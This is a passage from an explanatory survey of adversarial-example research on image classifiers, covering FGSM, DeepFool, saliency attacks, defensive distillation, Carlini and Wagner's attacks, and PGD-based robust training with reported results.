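A larger perturbation budget did not make single-step attacks such as FGSM more effective. It did help iterative attacks that moved towards the least likely label, but not those that moved away from the correct label. Recomputing the gradient at each step was therefore not enough by itself. Success also depended on whether the attack raised the probability of the least likely label or lowered that of the correct one.

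### Printed and photographed images

Until 2016, experiments with small changes to images had fed the altered files straight into the network. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the altered images would still be misclassified after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and used QR codes in the corners to crop each picture automatically. They did not control the lighting or distance but pointed the camera roughly straight at the page. Each test used about 100 images.

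They called the share of successful attacks that photography undid the destruction rate. It counts images that the network labelled correctly before the attack, wrongly after it, and correctly again in the photograph. These are the results for ε = 16:

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on their photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
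| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Many steps away from the right label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The attacks rank in the opposite order in the first two columns. The attack that almost always succeeded on image files was the weakest once the images were printed and photographed. The network labelled 60.0% of that attack's photographed images correctly, compared with 71.1% of the clean photographs from the same test. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks rely on finely matched pixel values, which printing and photography disturb.

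The results for the preselected images support this. The researchers chose only images whose altered files the network mislabeled with at least 80% confidence. With FGSM, these images survived more often than random ones, as an attacker would expect, but with the iterated attacks they survived less often. In separate tests without a printer, changing brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterated ones.

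The researchers also demonstrated the attack by holding printouts in front of a phone running an app that used a different network. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine and mislabelled the altered versions, but the researchers gave no success rate for it.

None of these attacks searched for changes that would still work when photographed, which is why the iterated changes of 2016 were fragile. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attack that searches for one change that works across many viewpoints and other transformations. The attack produced a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet network consistently classified as a rifle.

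### Weak transfer and leaked labels

Iterated changes also transferred less well to other networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues used one Inception v3 network to alter 1,000 photographs, with ε = 16, and tested the altered photographs on a second network of the same design trained from a different random start.

| Attack | Share of successful images that also fooled the second network | Error rate of the second network on all attacked images |
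| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 56% | 52% |
| Many steps away from the right label | 46% | 51% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 13% | 32% |

They suggested that the iterated attacks overfit to the weights of the network they were made for. They also pointed out that weak transfer gives some protection against an attacker who cannot see the target. By the measure in the last column, however, FGSM and the basic iterative method were about equally good, because the iterated attack fooled the first network more often. Only the least-likely attack was clearly worse, raising the second network's error about ten percentage points above its rate on clean images.

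The same experiments showed that a one-step test can be badly misleading. A network trained on FGSM images labelled 76.6% of clean photographs correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM photographs. Kurakin and colleagues attributed the higher accuracy on FGSM photographs to label leaking, in which the network identifies the correct label from the pattern of FGSM's changes. When they trained and tested with one step towards the least likely label, which does not use the correct label, accuracy on attacked images stayed between 72.0% and 73.4%. The effect also vanished under iterated attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied. They recommended against using FGSM with the true label to evaluate robustness.

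*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this account because it found label leaking even in attacks that did not use the true label. After one-step training, the gradients at a clean image and at its attacked version can point in slightly opposite directions. A step that should raise the loss then lowers it, as in the example with u and v. On either account, the network has adapted to the particular step used in training.

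Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks. This took a lot of computation, did not make the networks more robust, and reduced their accuracy on clean images. They wondered whether much larger networks were needed. In 2017, others made such training work on smaller images.

### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

All the attacks so far use a fixed budget. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) instead wanted to measure the smallest change that would make a classifier mislabel each image. Szegedy and colleagues had the same aim, but *DeepFool* avoids their slow L-BFGS search.

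DeepFool treats a network with two classes as linear around the current point, uses the distance formula for linear classifiers to step to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. With f as the score, the update is:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

Suppose the input has one feature, x, which starts at 2, and the score is x² − 1, so the true boundary is at 1. At 2, the score is 3 and its slope is 4, so the first step is −0.75, which moves x to 1.25. The next two steps move it to 1.025 and then 1.0003. The program then increases the total change by 2% to make sure x crosses the boundary.

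With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the current label's lead over that class by the length of the difference between the gradients of their scores. It then steps towards the nearest class, which may not be the rival with the highest score. For example, a rival 2 points behind is 0.5 away if the gap closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, while a rival 1 point behind is 1 away if the gap closes at a rate of 1.

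The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the change divided by the ℓ2 size of the image:

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On the CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.18 for FGSM and over 50 for L-BFGS. Comparing the size of DeepFool's changes with FGSM's is somewhat unfair, because FGSM is designed for the ℓ∞ norm and the researchers used one ε for all images, just large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When they measured changes in ℓ∞ and adapted DeepFool to that norm, FGSM's changes were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

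Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used DeepFool to check whether FGSM measures a defence accurately. They trained the CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM images and measured its robustness with both attacks. FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a drop in robustness after the first pass through the data. Further training on DeepFool images raised robustness by about 40% on the CIFAR-10 network and 50% on MNIST. However, they measured those gains with DeepFool, the same attack they had used in training, which is the weakness they had found in the FGSM test.

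### Changing a few pixels

A spammer changes a few words completely. The saliency attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* treats images in the same way, changing a few pixels as much as possible and leaving the rest alone. It computes how fast each class's output changes with each pixel, a table of derivatives called the Jacobian. For a target label t, it then scores every pair of pixels p and q by two sums:

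α = combined effect of p and q on the output for t

β = combined effect of p and q on the outputs for all other labels

The attack picks the pair of pixels with the largest −αβ among those with α positive and β negative, sets both to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. Papernot and colleagues used pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. In their example, one pixel has an effect of 5 on the target class and 0.1 on the other classes combined, while another has effects of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they do, with effects of 4.5 and −5.9. The ranking of pixels can change after every pair, unlike the ranking of words in a linear filter, which is fixed.

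They made 270,000 attempts on MNIST digits, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for 30,000 images, and allowed the attack to change up to 14.5% of the pixels. The attack produced the target label 97.1% of the time, changing an average of 32 of the 784 pixels when it succeeded. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

The changed pixels are easy to see as isolated white dots on a black background, so the researchers tested whether people could still read the digits. Participants recruited online correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more. Changing 32 pixels is well below the 14.29% threshold, so people could usually still read the digit.

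### A defence that made the gradients vanish

In 2015 many of the same researchers proposed a defence, defensive distillation, and tested it against the saliency attack. It concerns the last layer of a network, the softmax, which converts one raw score per class into probabilities. The raw scores are called logits and written z. The softmax can include a constant T, the temperature:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

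Ordinary networks use T = 1. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Distillation was originally a way of training a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used two networks of the same size:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, for example T = 100.
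2. Use its probabilities to relabel the training images. A badly written 7 might become "60% a 7, 40% a 1".
3. Train a second network on these softer labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels in defensive distillation to stop the network from becoming overconfident, and the high training temperature to make its output less sensitive to small changes in the input. They thought this low sensitivity would persist in the weights after the temperature returned to 1.

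The results were striking. For each temperature they made 900 attempts on each dataset, taking 100 images and all nine wrong labels for each:

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points and shrank the gradients by factors as large as 10³⁰. At T = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that the network had become smoother. They acknowledged that L-BFGS or FGSM might still work, but wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race", because existing attacks were already close to optimal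 for any model. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence withstood FGSM too.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave a different explanation the same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. During training the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger. With two classes, for example, a probability of 98.2% requires the winning logit to lead by 4 after the division, and therefore by 400 before it. Once the temperature is back at 1, the losing class has a probability of e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The 32-bit format usually used for these numbers rounds anything so small to zero, so the gradient of the probability becomes zero too. Carlini and Wagner measured the logits on MNIST and found an average total size of 5.8 for an ordinary network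 and 482 for a distilled one.

Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which is largest, so the distilled network gives every image the same label at temperature 1 as at temperature 100. Returning the temperature to 1 therefore removed the attacker's gradient without moving the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues' small networks had similarly seemed robust in 2013 because the curve at their output was nearly flat.

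Carlini and Wagner fixed the saliency attack by dividing the logits by 100 again before computing the gradient. They also changed how it chose pixels, subtracting the two effects instead of multiplying them, and altered one pixel at a time. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing an average of 36 pixels. Although they had tuned it for that network, it also succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary one, with 45 pixels changed.

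The original form of the saliency attack used logits, whose gradients do not vanish, but it also failed on distilled networks because it gives equal weight to all changes in the logits. For example, it might reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit from 10 to 20 because the pixel also raises another class's logit from −40 to −20, even though that class still has practically no chance of being chosen. Distillation worsens this problem by making the logits larger.

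### Carlini and Wagner's attack

A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced this repair with a general attack. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, by minimising a weighted sum:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′)

They made the search more reliable in three ways. The most important was the choice of f, which compares logits rather than probabilities:

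f(x′) = max( largest logit among the other labels − logit of t, −κ )

If the right label's logit is 9 and the target's is 4, f is 5. It falls by 1 for every point the gap narrows, however confident the network is. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target draws level, and after that the search only makes the change to the input smaller. If κ is 20 instead, f keeps falling until the target leads by 20.

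They also kept pixel values between 0 and 1 without any clipping, by writing each pixel as

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and searching over w, which can take any value. Finally, they ran 20 rounds of binary search for the best c, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f on ordinary networks. On MNIST, with the tanh substitution and randomly chosen targets, the logit margin succeeded every time, with an average change of 3.47. The same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. The training loss that Szegedy and colleagues had used always succeeded, but with larger changes, averaging 4.35. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows about half a million times larger near the boundary, so no single c suits the whole search. Replacing tanh with clipping after each step mattered much less than the choice of f, lowering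 the logit margin's average change slightly to 3.41.

Carlini and Wagner built two more attacks using the same objective function f. One minimises the number of changed pixels. It runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel whose change contributes least. The other minimises the largest change to any pixel. It penalises only changes above a limit, and lowers that limit by 10% whenever every change is below it.

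Single-step attacks did particularly badly in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. On ImageNet, FGSM reached a randomly chosen wrong label for 2% of images at any ε, the iterated sign method for 99% and the new attack for all of them. The new attack's largest change to any pixel averaged 0.006, or about one and a half grey levels. On MNIST it changed 16 pixels, compared with 56 for the original saliency attack. DeepFool, which aims for any wrong label, made changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as the new attack did when aimed at the easiest label. For the easiest label on CIFAR-10, the iterated sign method's largest change was 0.0078 and the new attack's was 0.0092, so Carlini and Wagner's abstract is not quite right to describe their attacks as never worse than earlier ones.

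Against distilled networks, all three of their attacks reached the chosen label for every image. These are the average changes for random targets, with distillation at T = 100:

| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 size | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

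Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the ℓ2 change their attack needed, but the resulting 0.60, spread over 3,072 values, is still less than three grey levels per value. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older saliency attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the average change the new ℓ2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

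Carlini and Wagner's last experiment attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They generated adversarial images on an ordinary MNIST network with different values of κ and tested them on other networks. Almost every image fooled a second ordinary network once κ reached about 20, and a distilled network once it reached 40. Distillation had not removed the adversarial examples, and an attacker could find them using another model. The result also suggests that iterated attacks need not transfer badly if they aim far enough past the boundary, as Szegedy and colleagues had found when they enlarged their changes to the images.

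Carlini and Wagner did not know why FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits by T. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a simple gradient-sign attack gets past distillation if it aims at a chosen label. The gradients make this plausible. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the label used in the loss. When that label is the correct one and its probability is almost 1, every entry is close to zero. When it is a wrong target, the entries are about +1 for the correct label and −1 for the target, so the gradient disappears only if the program rounds the probabilities to zero before taking their logarithm. If the 2019 report is right, a simple attack was always enough to defeat distillation, but Carlini and Wagner describe their own FGSM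 as targeted, so the two reports disagree, possibly because the programs differed.

### When a failed attack is evidence

A failed attack may only mean that the search stopped too early or went the wrong way. Papernot and colleagues accurately measured the success rate of one version of one attack at 0.45%. Their conclusion about the network depended on the assumption that this attack was close to optimal, and the gradients of 10⁻⁴⁰ were a reason to doubt that.

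Carlini and Wagner therefore asked anyone proposing a defence to find out why existing attacks fail on it, and whether a small modification would make them work. They recommended attacking the defended network directly with the strongest method available, and checking whether high-confidence adversarial examples made for an undefended network also fool the defended one. Many later defences were tested only on weak attacks and failed against stronger ones. Passing both tests would not prove a defence secure, because Carlini and Wagner's attack is a search that can get stuck and miss adversarial examples.

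## Projected gradient descent and robust training, 2017

Papernot and colleagues had designed a defence first and then looked for attacks to test it. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues instead began by defining what a network must achieve to withstand every permitted change to its input, and then looked for a way to train one to do so. Little about their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), was new, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark for defences.

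### Attack and defence in one formula

The goal is to choose the weights θ that solve

min over θ of: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes. With an ℓ∞ budget, S contains every change that moves no feature by more than ε. The part in brackets is the attack: hold the network fixed and find the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the defence, which adjusts the weights to make the average of those worst losses as small as possible. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since the work of Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

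Earlier methods approximate this formula. FGSM estimates the inner maximum with one step, so training on FGSM images uses that estimate instead of the true maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, whereas the formula includes only the loss on attacked images.

A good solution would guarantee robustness within the attack budget. If a network mislabels an image, it gives the right label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the highest loss that any permitted change can cause is below 0.69, the image is therefore safe from every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented. But an attack program finds a high loss and may miss the maximum, so it can't provide this guarantee.

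The formula also treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object that training methods based on this idea have not produced enough robustness. One weakness is that a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. Suppose one change to an input leaves the right label with a probability of 0.40 and divides the rest evenly among nine others. The network is still right, at a loss of 0.92. Another change gives the right label 0.45 and a single rival 0.55. The network is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises the loss would therefore pick the first change, which the network still classifies correctly.

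### The attack step by step

PGD attacks one image x as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the permitted region, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to every feature.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step α, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region. With an ℓ∞ budget, this means resetting any feature that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
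5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, or until the loss stops rising.

The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly odd name. It refers to the negative of the loss.

Take again the made-up loss that rises by 2u + v − 4uv when two features change by u and v, each limited to between −1 and 1. The gradient is (2 − 4v, 1 − 4u). Here are two runs with steps of 0.5:

| | Run A: u, v | Rise in loss | Run B: u, v | Rise in loss |
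| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random start | 0.5, −0.3 | 1.30 | −0.4, 0.7 | 1.02 |
| After step 1 | 1, −0.8 | 4.40 | −0.9, 1 | 2.80 |
| After step 2 | 1, −1 | 5.00 | −1, 1 | 3.00 |

At the start of run A the gradient is (3.2, −1), so u rises by 0.5 and v falls by 0.5. The next step takes the point to (1.5, −1.3), outside the permitted region, and projection returns it to (1, −1). Run B reaches the opposite corner. Both runs then stop, because the gradient at each corner points out of the region. If the label changes once the loss has risen by 4, run A succeeds and run B fails. An attacker therefore repeats PGD from several starts and keeps the best result.

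The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues has the same steps 2 to 5 but starts at the original image, so repeating it gives the same answer. The 2013 loop of Biggio and colleagues also projected, but it moved along the gradient, scaled to length 1, instead of using only the gradient's signs. Mądry and colleagues called PGD the standard method for large constrained problems. They contributed by studying how well it solves the inner problem and by successfully training networks against it.

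### A hundred thousand starts

Deep networks' losses have many peaks, and earlier researchers had assumed that finding the highest one was hopeless, so they settled for the linear approximation behind FGSM. To see how serious the problem was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD until the loss levelled off, from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. They tested both networks with ordinary training and networks trained against PGD.

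The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the changes were nearly at right angles to one another. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Yet the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower for the PGD-trained networks.

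Some of the changes that PGD found pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation would have predicted that they lowered the loss. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues had counted attack directions with a method that relies on this approximation, and it misses such changes when the budget is large.

From this evidence, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much higher peaks than PGD does. PGD would then be a "universal" first-order attack, and a network that withstands it would withstand all other first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which protects messages only against opponents with limited computing power. They considered the class of first-order attacks broad enough to matter because nearly everyone in machine learning optimises with first-order methods.

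The experiment is weaker evidence for the conjecture than 100,000 starts might suggest. If one start in 100,000 led to a much higher peak, there would still be a 37% chance that every run missed it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist and argued only that gradient methods would have trouble finding them. A more serious problem is that all the runs used the same loss and the same kind of step, so they could all fail for the same reason. On a distilled network, where most gradients are practically zero, 100,000 runs would probably also have all ended at a low loss, even though the network was easy to fool.

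Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient methods would not do much better than PGD, which could be true even if all of them, including PGD, missed the worst-case change. Later accounts sometimes overstate this claim. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* credits them with arguing that PGD can find the worst-case change.

### Which way to move the weights

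Training also has to solve the outer problem, and the worst change to an image depends on the weights being trained. The natural method is to find a bad change with PGD, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on the altered image. This does not obviously lower the worst loss, because another change may become the worst one after the step.

Mądry and colleagues justified the method with a theorem that Danskin published in 1967. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image after the change δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over the permitted set S. The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded. It also requires g to have a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously. If the weights then move in a direction h, the worst loss changes at the rate

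φ′(θ; h) = max of h·∇_θ g(θ, δ*) over all worst changes δ*

If only one change δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of φ is ∇_θ g(θ, δ*), computed with δ* held fixed. Training can then ignore how the worst change shifts when the weights move slightly, because that shift has no first-order effect on φ.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. ReLU units have a kink where they switch on, so the loss is not smooth everywhere. Mądry and colleagues thought this harmless because training practically never lands exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only a local peak, but they argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. This shows that a small training step lowers the loss around the change PGD found, but it doesn't cover the rest of the permitted region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges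 that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is unsolved, and relies on the good results in practice. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a poor inner solution can give a misleading training step, and people usually stop the inner search early.

The third difficulty went unnoticed for longer. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that if several changes tie for the worst, a training step on any one of them still lowers the worst loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved it with a counterexample. A small made-up case shows what goes wrong. Suppose two changes to an image both give a loss of 3, and the network has two weights:

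| Move of the weights | First loss | Second loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise weight a by t | +2t | −t |
| Raise weight b by t | +t | +t |
| Training step on the first change: lower a by 2t and b by t | −5t | +t |
| Lower b by t | −t | −t |

The training step lowers the first loss but raises the second, so the worst loss goes up, however small t is. Lowering b alone would have reduced both. The published proof shows that the worst loss rises when the weights move along the gradient. Its conclusion that the worst loss falls when they move the opposite way does not follow, because the worst loss can rise in both directions when the two losses are tied.

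Exact ties may be rare, but a training step has a finite size, so near-ties can cause the same trouble. If the second loss starts at 2.99 and t is 0.02, the step still raises the worst loss, from 3 to 3.01. The landscape study had found many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so near-ties are probably common. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the best direction depends on all the worst changes together. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that approximates this direction from a finite set of those changes. However, they reported that PGD training works better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and that theory cannot yet explain this. Using a new random start each time an image comes up may help, because training then meets different peaks in turn.

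### What the trained networks withstood

Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training, whatever the gaps in the theory. For MNIST they used a network with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer, and trained it against 40 PGD steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10 they used a much larger network and seven steps of two grey levels with ε = 8/255, or eight grey levels. These are the shares of test images that the trained networks labelled correctly:

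| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's objective | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD images made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest PGD attack took 100 steps from each of 20 starts on MNIST and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM, and the CIFAR-10 network's fell from 95.2% to 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. The adversarially trained networks resisted iterative white-box attacks at these budgets better than any previously reported. Mądry and colleagues still described the CIFAR-10 result as far from satisfactory, since the attack succeeded on more than half of the images. They published their code and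 invited others to attack both networks, and later attacks lowered the scores somewhat.

Repeating the 40-step MNIST attack from 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. The local maxima that different starts reach may have nearly equal loss, but the differences determine whether about 3% of the digits are misclassified. The test with Carlini and Wagner's objective is also weaker support for the conjecture than it appears, because Mądry and colleagues still used PGD to maximise that objective and so did not test a different search method.

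The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer had 32 filters, but after training only three were in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter passes on a pixel's brightness above some threshold and outputs zero below it. With a threshold of 0.5 and an ε of 0.3, for example, an attack can't change the filter's output for any pixel darker than 0.2. The network had learned to do something similar to rounding pixels to black or white. When Mądry and colleagues built the network's tricks into a model by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

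The MNIST network's thresholds may have misled Madry and colleagues about its robustness in other norms. They reported that it also kept good accuracy under PGD with ℓ2 changes of up to 4.5, large enough to confuse a person. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Sharma and Chen which found that small changes in other norms do defeat the network. PGD probably missed such changes because the thresholds hide the gradient. An ℓ2 attacker can brighten a few dark pixels enough to cross a threshold, but the gradient for those pixels is zero until they cross it, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

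### Why robust networks have to be larger

A classifier may need a much more complicated decision boundary to label images correctly under attack than to label clean images, because the boundary has to pass between the boxes of permitted changes around the images, not just between the images themselves.

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a tiny network with two and four filters in its convolutional layers and repeatedly doubling its size. The small networks classified digits well when trained on clean images. When trained against PGD, they gave every digit the same label, which is useless but which no attack can change, and training produced nothing better. As the networks grew, the worst-case loss after training kept falling.

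On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one that had layers ten times as wide:

| Network and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, against FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, against PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
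| Wide, against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Widening the PGD-trained network added eight percentage points to its accuracy on clean images but only two under the 20-step attack. This suggests that the extra capacity mostly recovered clean-image accuracy lost through robust training. Kurakin and colleagues had wondered whether iterated training on ImageNet needed much larger networks. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with that suggestion, but one comparison on small images is not enough to settle the question.

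The two FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, a sign of label leaking, and classified no images correctly under seven steps of PGD. Networks with ordinary training did slightly better against PGD. Mądry and colleagues add that FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against when ε is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar changes.

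### How one-step training fails

Tramèr and colleagues traced such failures to sharp curvature in the loss near each image and used the min-max formula to explain how this curvature arises. If training replaces the true maximum with the one-step attack, a network can lower its loss by making that attack fail instead of becoming robust.

They measured this effect in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved, but on the trained network it achieved only 7%. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), rather than vanishing as they do after distillation, but they pointed in directions that didn't help the attacker. Training had weakened the attack itself, because images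 altered using the trained network's gradients also fooled other networks less often. An undefended Inception v4 mislabelled 31.1% of these images, compared with 39.2% of those made on the ordinary network.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the attacked training images from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not distort. This lowered Inception v3's worst error rate under attacks transferred from other models from 40.8% to about 34%, but it did not help against white-box iterative attacks. One of their networks led the first round of a 2017 defence competition with 70 entries. They also trained an MNIST network on a one-step attack with a random start, and it labelled over 90% of digits correctly under that attack but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

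PGD training avoids this trap but is slow, because a seven-step attack needs seven extra gradients for every update of the weights. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training can work after all if each attack starts from a uniformly random point in the permitted region. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with a strong PGD attack of 50 steps from ten starts:

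| Training attack | No attack | PGD | Training time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step ε | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

"Fast is better than free" concluded that FGSM training is as effective as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, its FGSM training matches the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published, but not the 50.69% from PGD training with the same modern speed-ups. On MNIST, an exact verification method confirmed that small networks were robust. It proved that 96.8% of digits were safe at ε = 0.1 after FGSM training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

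The zeros in the table come from what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD can rise normally for much of training and then suddenly drop to zero, with no warning sign in the accuracy on clean images. They recommended testing the model with PGD on a small batch during training and stopping when its accuracy begins to drop.

They thought the random start works by giving the network more varied attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' version had changed every pixel by exactly 0 or ±ε, and a step of 2ε always ends at ±ε, so neither method trains the network on values in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, which is that the random start shortens the change, keeping it where the straight-line approximation is better. If the start is independent of the gradient's signs, a step of ε ends about 18% closer to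 the image on average (in root mean square) than a full change of ±ε in every pixel. A step of 2ε ends no closer, so its failure fits both explanations.

In either case, the random start does not remove the problem. The same paper reports that at ε = 16/255, networks trained using FGSM with a random start reach 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for networks trained using PGD. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used no random starts and instead switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began. The network recovered each time and became robust, which suggests that the ability to recover matters more than where the attack starts.

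### Whether a small ℓ∞ budget describes anyone

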